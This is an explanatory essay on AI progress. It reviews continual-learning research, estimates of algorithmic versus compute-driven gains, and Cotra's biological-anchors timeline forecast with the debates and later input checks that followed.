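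Changing the model's parameters as it works would make the learning permanent, but it often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material damages what the network already knew. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a large table of memory slots to a language model. Each text activates only a few slots. To teach the model new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent after ordinary training on the same facts and 71 percent after training with a popular method that adjusts fewer parameters.

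Another approach is to have a model write its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model read a passage, write notes on it and then train on the notes. They rewarded notes that helped the model answer questions without the passage. Accuracy was 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone and 47 percent with notes written after this reward training, slightly better than with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1. But as the model trained on more passages, its accuracy on earlier ones fell.

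*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, turns fast learning in context into a lasting change. Their method uses two copies of a model:

1. The first copy sees a new task together with an expert's demonstration of how to do it.
2. The second copy attempts the task without the demonstration.
3. The computer adjusts the second copy so that its choices become more like those of the first.

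Training on the second copy's own attempts disturbs the rest of the model less than copying the expert's answers would. In the experiments, one model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones. This makes the gap between learning in context and learning permanently look more like an engineering problem than evidence of a missing core algorithm. But the method can only preserve what the model can pick up from a demonstration, and a person learns far more than a handful of skills in a new job.

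Long projects pose the same problem as the slow tests Byrnes described. A model that learns only whether each month-long project succeeded gets at most 12 bits a year, whereas a person learns from hundreds of small surprises along the way. A model that learned from those surprises too would need far fewer attempts. It would also have to separate general lessons from private details. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the example of an AI accountant that learns useful methods along with its clients' secrets. Its developers would want to share the methods, but not the secrets, with every other copy of the model. Merging what thousands of copies have learned in different jobs may also damage the skills of each.

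## How much past AI progress came from ideas and how much from scale

AI systems have improved greatly since 2012, partly because people found better methods and partly because they used far more computation. If most of the improvement came from better methods, one more good idea might replace a great deal of computation, but such a shortcut would be a break from how the field has advanced so far if most of it came from computation.

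### The Bitter Lesson

People on both sides of the debate cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, to whom Patel attributed the case for a hidden core of intelligence. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

Sutton's first example is chess. Most researchers tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching an enormous number of positions. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that needed more computation beat programs containing knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton says that building in human knowledge always helped at first, but later stopped helping and even held researchers back. He thinks two kinds of method, search and learning,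 can keep improving with more computation.

Supporters of scaling emphasize the computation. People looking for a new algorithm can reply that search and learning are ideas too, and that someone had to work out how a program could learn by playing against itself. Sutton wants researchers to build in methods for making discoveries rather than the discoveries themselves, and Byrnes's simple core would fit that description. Sutton's essay is a stronger argument against Zador's plan to copy wiring rules from the brain than against Byrnes's core, although Sutton accepts that modern vision networks still have one such rule, convolution, built in.

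Sutton doesn't estimate how much of each victory came from the method and how much from faster computers. To separate the two, researchers pick a fixed level of performance and measure how the computation needed to reach it changes over time.

### Measuring progress in methods

The standard example is AlexNet, a network that greatly improved on earlier programs at recognizing objects in photographs in 2012. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, re-implemented 15 popular models from the following years and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet. By 2019, the best needed 44 times less. Over seven years, that is an annual gain of

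44^(1/7) ≈ 1.7

or a halving of the computation about every 16 months. Computer chips that doubled in performance every two years would have improved only 11-fold in that time. Cotra later drew on the AlexNet result in her forecast. If a laboratory in 2019 also had 100 times as much computation as AlexNet's designers, its effective compute was 4,400 times theirs.

*Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a paper by the research institute Epoch AI, points out that the share of progress credited to better methods depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more computation, so better methods seem to contribute little. But they might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, and then better methods seem to explain nearly everything.

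*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, analysed hundreds of published language models without retraining them. It starts from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. With the values that researchers at DeepMind estimated in 2022, the formula is

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A model with ten times as many parameters cuts the middle term by more than half. Ho and his co-authors assumed that better methods have the same effect as a larger *N* and *D*, and that this effect grows exponentially with time. They found that the computation needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

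Their method treats every laboratory as equally skilled at any given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got much higher estimates for 2023 to 2025. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, he set a series of thresholds on an index of benchmark scores. For each threshold, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median threshold gave a 16-fold fall per year in the compute needed, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

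Scher measured how quickly later models catch up with earlier ones, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier. Developers can use a strong model's answers to train a weaker one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. But somebody had to train the original first, so distillation doesn't show that the best laboratories could have reached a new level with so little compute.

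Estimates based on a few models are also very noisy. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If we treat that as a monthly rate, the annual gain is 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. Scher's estimates ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year depending on the threshold, and one reader took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher replied that he put little confidence in the exact figure, but that most of the results were still higher than he had expected.

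The table includes an estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, but the range for this estimate covers differences between families of models.

| Source | What it measures | Annual fall in computation needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | not given |
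| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, overall guess | Catching up with earlier models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

Ho reviews these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and guesses that the true figure is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. But he is suspicious of his own guess, because a tenfold annual gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models have fairly similar designs, so it's hard to see where a factor of a million could have come from.

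### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations on a small transformer, the kind of network that underlies today's language models. Ablations are experiments that remove or replace one component at a time to see how much it contributes.

Most components made little difference. A newer way of representing the order of words made training 1.44 times more efficient, and a newer activation function, which determines how each artificial neuron responds to its input, made it 1.17 times more efficient. Different schedules for adjusting the learning rate changed the result by less than 5 percent. The largest gain came from moving the step that keeps signals within a suitable range, which made training 1.87 times more efficient.

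The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes made since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold improvement, but together they produced only a 1.33-fold one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it, so the swap would exaggerate how much of the car's improvement came from the engine.

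The complete modern transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The total gain was still less than 100-fold after including other studies' estimates for improvements that couldn't be tested.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. In both cases, the loss above an unavoidable minimum of 1.9 shrank as training compute *C* grew:

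LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

The transformer has the larger exponent, so it gets more out of each increase in computation. If we set the two losses equal and solve for the computation each network needs, a transformer can match an LSTM that used *C* with less computation by a factor of about

C^0.28 / 4,200

The transformer's advantage is 7 at 10^16 FLOP, 26 at 10^18, 94 at 10^20 and 340 at 10^22. It nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in computation, even if nobody invents anything new. By contrast, transformers with and without the four later changes had almost the same exponent.

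The only other gain they found that depends on scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended that a laboratory with ten times as much computation make its model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The mistake mattered little for small models but a lot for large ones.

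At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the scale of notable models in 2023, the gains since the LSTM multiply to about 3,360:

| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Correct balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 |

The first two make up 88 percent of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over a decade.

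The rate of progress therefore depends on what the new models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency rises by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because it is always twice theirs.

These figures are uncertain because the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions are about models that used over ten thousand times as much. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller, the total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with curves that still fit the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so the comparison may be unfair.

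Scale may matter even more than the paper suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with computation. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

### The part played by data

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from better data. He compares Llama 2, trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with the later Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and questions aimed at benchmarks. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody includes in tests.

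Patel and Han tested the claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They collected typical model designs and public data sets from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together they made it about 15 times more efficient over six years, or 1.57 times per year. This is well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give.

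They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from almost everything. Many improvements to models also don't show up in such a small experiment, because they were mainly meant to stop very large training runs from failing.

Byrnes offers a rough breakdown of one real case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computation to train GPT-2 in 2019. A program called nanochat now produces a model that does as well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests these factors:

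6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

The individual numbers are guesses. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, learning algorithms have become less than ten times more efficient since 2018. Amodei guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year, which would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counted some improvements twice. If a company buys more chips and its engineers work hard to keep the larger cluster running as efficiently as the old one, the gain is in computation and shouldn't also count as a better algorithm. Byrnes acknowledges that Amodei knows far more about training language models than he does.

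Better data is a poor substitute for a model that learns better. In Chollet's terms, a model that improves because someone wrote more suitable exercises is better prepared, but it may be no quicker at learning something its developers didn't prepare it for.

### Shortcuts on small computers

Byrnes expects the right algorithm to reach human level with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold every year, a model as good as GPT-4 could be trained with that amount after about six years, or after three if it fell tenfold every year. But a large part of the measured progress may come from methods that help most at large scale, so developers with little compute should expect slower gains than these rates suggest. No known method in the history of language models has made small training runs thousands of times more efficient.

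This is evidence against reaching Byrnes's figure by gradual improvement, but weaker evidence against his algorithm, which would work differently from language models. Researchers with growing budgets also had good reason to keep the methods that worked best with more computation, so they may have overlooked ones that suit small computers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an AI system's training compute sets a limit on its capabilities that better algorithms cannot raise. Even a huge algorithmic advance would then have little effect until someone had enough compute to use it. If real learning algorithms are at all like this, an insight would be less of a shortcut than it seems.

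Scale also affects which ideas researchers find. A researcher with only a few chips would discard a method that does worse than existing ones in small experiments, even if it would do much better in large ones. Forethought points out that such methods become easier to notice as computation grows. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, its inventor could hardly miss its advantage, because even a badly built one might be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM at today's scale.

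### Whether progress has come in jumps

A major discovery doesn't necessarily cause a sudden jump in what AI can do. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain in efficiency up to 2023, measured in orders of magnitude. But much of that gain came gradually, as companies trained larger models. At the scale of 2017, the transformer was perhaps 77 times more efficient than an LSTM, which is still about four years of progress at a rate of threefold a year.

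Hernandez and Brown cite an older review by Katja Grace, who studied chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving over several decades. She found that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve. Grace warned that these fields may have progressed unusually fast, since people are more likely to measure progress where there is a lot of it.

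A more recent example is OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model introduced in 2024 and trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that this training improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, although each answer costs more to produce. Forethought thinks this kind of training was probably the greatest single advance of recent years. It also depends partly on scale, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes, and a weak model may never solve a problem at all.

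A common scale for many benchmarks makes it easier to see whether o1 was a jump. Ho and colleagues gave each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, then chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. GPT-4 is at 1.60, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.97, and o1 is at 2.28. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 equals about seven months of progress at the average rate, although they came out only two months apart.

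Scores on a single benchmark can also jump when ability is rising steadily. Under the formula, scores on a benchmark with a slope of 10 go from 10 to 90 percent when ability increases by only 0.44, which takes less than ten months at the average rate. This may partly explain the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026, so that rise doesn't by itself prove that anyone had found a new core idea.

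Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, which fits the idea that reasoning models increased the rate of progress more than they caused a single jump. The index rose 16.5 points in 21 months, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024. Over the next 21 months it rose about 25 points, to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on that model. No company publicly announced a new core idea comparable to the transformer during the later period, but companies keep many of their methods secret, so the faster rise doesn't show that scale alone was responsible.

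METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks AI systems can complete. It times skilled people on each task and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold increase in 29 months. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The series therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed since then.

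Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores predict METR's results fairly well, with a formula under which an increase of 0.55 in ability multiplies the task length by

e^(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6

Both measures point to rapid progress with known methods. Neither directly measures how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar job.

### One discovery of a different kind

A long record of steady progress is only weak evidence against a single large discovery. Suppose researchers have had a 5 percent chance each year of finding an algorithm like the one Byrnes describes. The chance of finding none in the roughly 14 years since AlexNet would be 0.95^14, or about 49 percent. At 20 percent a year, it would be 0.8^14, or about 4 percent. That they haven't found one makes the higher rate unlikely, but it only halves the odds of a 5 percent annual chance relative to no chance. Many more people work on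 AI now than in 2012, so the annual chance may also have risen.

Past rates of improvement reflect the methods people were using at the time. A careful study of LSTMs in 2016 would have given no hint of how well transformers would scale. Byrnes adds that language model researchers seem to have come close to the best a given approach allows fairly quickly. He takes this as some support for his view that a new kind of algorithm would also mature quickly, though he admits the analogy is weak.

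## Forecasts built on the computation that training would need

Computation is easier to project than ideas, so forecasters often estimate when there will be enough of it rather than when somebody will make a discovery. The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's 2020 report, which proposed the evolution anchor. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much. Her median estimate was about 2050.

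The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose several biological quantities, called anchors, that might indicate how much computation training needs. Turn each into a probability distribution over FLOP.
2. Weight each anchor by the probability that it is the right guide.
3. Project effective compute by multiplying three trends: the money spent on the largest training run, the FLOP that a dollar buys, and the gain from better algorithms.
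4. For each future year, calculate the probability that the requirement is within reach. The median is the year in which this passes 50 percent.

The calculation in the last step is

P(affordable by year y) = sum over anchors of weight × P(requirement under that anchor ≤ effective compute in year y)

### The anchors and their weights

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
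|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A model as fast as the brain, with one parameter per byte of the genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
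| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

A 2022 summary of the report by Epoch AI gives the short horizon a weight of 15 percent and the long horizon 20 percent, but Cotra's own text gives the short horizon 20 percent and the long horizon 15 percent.

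The three horizon anchors start from the brain's speed. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her estimate for the brain. A network of the 2020 type that runs at this speed would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and networks with more parameters need more training examples. The training compute is then

(FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds of experience per example) × (number of examples)

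The middle term is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, it is the time needed to read the sentence. For running a company, it might be years. Suppose the model needs 10^14 examples (a round figure for illustration) and each takes 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours. Training then takes

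10^16 × 3 × 10^4 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP

which matches the median for the medium horizon. A horizon a thousand times longer would need a thousand times more computation. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered the long horizon a cautious default, because it assumes that developers can't avoid slow feedback by splitting long tasks into short ones or by asking people to judge partial results. She thought there was an 80 percent chance that this much computation or less would be enough.

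Under the genome anchor, the model has only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, so it needs far fewer training examples. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model. She calculated that if they could, a model that learns unfamiliar video games within minutes might have cost only about $2.25 million to train in 2020. But nobody had produced one.

The lifetime anchor is the closest to Byrnes's view, since it assumes that machines can learn about as efficiently as people. Cotra multiplied the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime by about a thousand, partly because existing systems needed much more experience than people do. For example, a person would need about a hundred lifetimes to read the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. She also set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero, and reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27. AlphaStar had used 10^23 FLOP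 at a cost of about a million dollars, and if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already.

### From computation to a date

Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. If they double every two years, effective compute grows each year by a factor of

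2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 2.6

Suppose the largest training run of 2025 costs a billion dollars. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, judging by the cost of AlphaStar. By 2025, the price of computation has fallen fourfold and algorithms have become 5.7 times more efficient, so the run is equivalent to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The median requirement for the medium-horizon anchor is about 13 million times that. At 2.6-fold growth a year, reaching it takes 17 years, until about 2042. The anchors that require more computation, and the 10 percent chance that none of the anchors is enough, make the overall median later.

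According to Epoch AI, the full model gave transformative AI a probability of 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The probability passed 50 percent in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which she released the report, that many of the numbers were still in flux.

David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* mainly criticizes the draft's "ecumenical" approach to anchors that conflict with one another. Suppose one method puts the requirement at 10^28 FLOP and another at 10^41, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. If both are noisy measurements of the same quantity, the standard formula for combining them gives about 3 × 10^34, which is very unlikely under either method alone. Cotra instead treated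 the anchors as rival hypotheses, at most one of which is right. This keeps the uncertainty wide, but the median can fall between the hypotheses, at a value that none of them supports.

### The evolution anchor as a ceiling

The evolution anchor hardly affects the overall median. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, notes that using the medium-horizon anchor alone would barely change the result, because the anchors requiring the least and the most compute roughly cancel out. The evolution anchor matters more as an upper limit. If training needs at most 10^41 FLOP, growth in effective compute should eventually be enough even if nobody finds a much better approach.

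A simple extrapolation makes this look fairly close. Take a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 24 times the estimate for GPT-4. Reaching 10^41 requires a further factor of 2 × 10^14, so the wait in years is

log(2 × 10^14) / log(annual growth factor)

Alexander cites an estimate that effective compute has recently grown about 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, it would take 14 years to reach the amount that training would need. At 3.6-fold a year, the rate he says earlier forecasts assumed, it would take 26 years.

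Neither figure is reliable, because so much of the growth would have to come from more chips and electricity. The faster rate combines a 3.6-fold annual increase in physical computation with a threefold gain from algorithms. After 14 years, the largest run would perform about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. On H100 chips, that would use as much energy as the world now uses in about 45 years. Even if chips became fifty times more efficient by then, the run would use about a year's worth.

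The cost would be just as unrealistic. If prices fell as Cotra assumed, spending on the largest run would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, or a millionfold in 14 years. Starting from a billion dollars today, it would reach 10^15 dollars, several times what the world economy produces in a year. Algorithms would also have to become about four million times more efficient, but Cotra allowed at most a 100,000-fold gain for this anchor.

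At the slower rate, training would need even more energy, because less of the growth comes from algorithms. If algorithms improve by 30 percent a year, they become less than a thousand times more efficient in 26 years, and the largest run would need about 10^38 FLOP. On H100 chips, that run would use as much energy as the world now uses in about 200,000 years.

Cotra's model includes limits of this kind. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* reports that, on the evolution anchor alone, the model's chance of transformative AI doesn't reach 50 percent until about 2090 and then stays near that level. By then chips and algorithms have stopped improving in the model, and only economic growth adds computation. Cotra assumed that transformative AI won't arrive this century if training needs more computation than the evolution anchor. An upper limit of 10^41 FLOP on the training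 requirement therefore doesn't set a latest date for transformative AI.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). Alexander described the dispute the following year in *Biological Anchors*. In Yudkowsky's view, the computation that one process needs to produce intelligence is no guide to what a very different process would need, and worms eating other worms are very different from scientists working in laboratories. He argues that a new method changes how much computation is required, perhaps from something like evolution's total to something like a childhood's, rather than just helping developers reach a fixed requirement sooner.

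Cotra's model assumed that algorithms would improve at a steady rate, which Yudkowsky thought missed the most important changes. Alexander repeats Yudkowsky's example of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached professional level around 2016. If better methods only halve the necessary computation every two to three years, a programmer using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its computing power. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to work out how to train networks with many layers, and more computing power would not have made up for the missing knowledge.

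The example is a good objection to treating new ideas as a fixed reduction in the computation needed. But the amount that existing methods would require may still be useful as a forecast, since those methods may turn out to be enough before anyone replaces them. Yudkowsky answered that current methods would either lead to advanced AI fairly soon or be replaced. If they would not succeed until the 2050s, he expected researchers to discover something better first, so he thought Cotra's date was too late in either case.

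The second branch relies on an assumption about how quickly people make discoveries. Researchers might need a new method and fail to find it for a century. Yudkowsky gave few numbers of his own, but he offered the economist Bryan Caplan a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky then led Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked. His plain-language summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, had called her report the most informative forecast of transformative AI he knew, with some caveats. He replied to Yudkowsky that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions the report didn't make. Cotra hadn't claimed that developers would build transformative AI by training one enormous model with the methods of 2020. Asking when they could afford to do so only puts a bound on the date, because AI would arrive earlier if someone found a better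 method.

Epoch AI similarly calls the approach a "soft upper bound", because training one huge model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI. Cotra thought her model's probabilities were too low for later decades, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. She thought they were too high for the next few years, because regulation or some other unexpected obstacle might cause delays.

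The reply answers the charge that Cotra ignored new methods, but it leaves her without a forecast of when they will arrive. It also doesn't fit well with how she used the results. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that the model's forecast, about a 15 percent probability by 2036 and a median of about 2050, had been close to her overall beliefs at the time. If the model only provided a late bound, her own median should have been clearly earlier than the model's.

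Other people got very different dates from the same framework. Marius Hobbhahn's version, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, had a median of 2036. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to estimate some of the inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their answers changed the result substantially. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised Cotra's framework as the best available, remembers getting about 2030 when he put his own estimates into her spreadsheet.

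Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can produce either 2030 or 2050, the forecaster must be starting from an intuition and choosing inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working through the model had changed his intuitions. Both can happen. A model with uncertain inputs can still show which of them matter most, and people can then measure those inputs to find out whose estimates were closer.

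### How the inputs turned out

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. The following year Tom Davidson extended her model in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He kept the three factors of computation required, computation available and algorithmic progress, but added a feedback loop. In his model, as AI systems become able to do more kinds of work, they take over part of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up later progress. He gave a median of 2043 for AGI, which he defined as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

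In February 2026, Alexander compared these assumptions with what had happened since, using a 2025 review in which John Crox replaced the models' inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had been fairly accurate about spending and the price of computation, but they hadn't allowed for longer training runs. Their largest error was about algorithms, which they expected to become 30 percent more efficient each year, when the measured gain was 200 percent. Altogether, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. The error about algorithms accounts for about three-quarters of that difference, measured in orders of magnitude.

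Cotra had based her estimate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, which implies a gain of 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than on something nobody has yet built. However, matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, and measured progress tends to be faster on hard targets. Even the study's unadjusted rate would have raised total growth only to about 4.7-fold. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited that admission when he argued that such a complicated model might depend on just one or two inputs.

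Errors in the growth rate compound, so they can shift the forecast date more than errors in the anchor. At 3.6-fold growth a year, it takes 22 years to cover twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the medium horizon. At 10.7-fold growth, it takes 12 years. Making the requirement a thousand times larger adds only about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster. The disputes over worms and genomes therefore affected the date less than a single estimate based on image recognition.

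When Crox reran Davidson's model with the measured growth, its date for AGI moved to 2030. That date depends heavily on the uncertain estimate that methods improve threefold a year. If they improve only 1.57-fold a year, as Patel and Han found in small experiments, effective compute grows less than sixfold a year and takes about 16 years to grow by the same twelve orders of magnitude. Nobody has yet built AI that meets Cotra's or Davidson's definition, so only the inputs to these models have been tested, not the dates.

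Alexander also argues that evidence from METR rules out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and are approaching tasks that take a day, but haven't transformed the world. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience goes into each example the model learns from. Developers train language models mostly to predict the next word, which has a very short horizon, and the models can now finish tasks that take people hours. If anything, this supports the idea that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones.

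The amount of computation doesn't rule out the short horizon either. If methods became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is only about one-eightieth of the short-horizon median. But it is about ten times the lifetime median, so Cotra was probably right to give the lifetime anchor little weight for methods like those of 2020.

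### Whether reasoning models were a new paradigm

Alexander thinks no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has occurred. He sees only two clear breaks in the trends. The size of training runs began growing faster around 2010, before Cotra wrote, and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete began growing faster around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. He considers the second change interesting but too small to have upset the forecast. He thinks Yudkowsky's either-or argument correctly pointed to earlier dates, but because existing methods improved quickly, not because new ones replaced them.

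Critics reply that reasoning models were what Yudkowsky had in mind. Earlier generations of GPT each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the last, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of the improvement came from longer reasoning, which a forecast that counted only training compute would have missed. Others think the advantage of longer reasoning is limited, because long answers can cost more than paying a person to do the work.

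Alexander has the better case on the scale of Cotra's model. Ho and Berg estimate that the new training was worth about a tenfold increase in compute, which is one order of magnitude out of twelve, or about a year of growth at the measured rate. The critics are right that a new idea changed how developers turn computation into ability, and that nobody could have found it by extending a graph of training compute. Yudkowsky didn't say how large a change would count as a new paradigm, so we can't tell from this episode whether his prediction came true.

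Trends in computation were a good guide to what known methods could do. The worst error was in the input for new ideas, where forecasters misjudged the combined effect of many improvements, most of them small. A rare discovery is even harder to forecast, because there may be no sign of it in the data until someone makes it.

Replacing the biological anchors with better measurements doesn't remove this problem. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* bounds the requirement without using the brain or evolution. It relies on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a network's performance to its size and training. These are easier to check than the biological estimates, but they are measured on existing networks, so nobody can use them to work out what a different kind of algorithm would need. Similarly, Cotra was considering 2020 methods when she gave zero probability to a requirement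 as low as Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

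## What researchers expect, and how a possible shortcut changes the date

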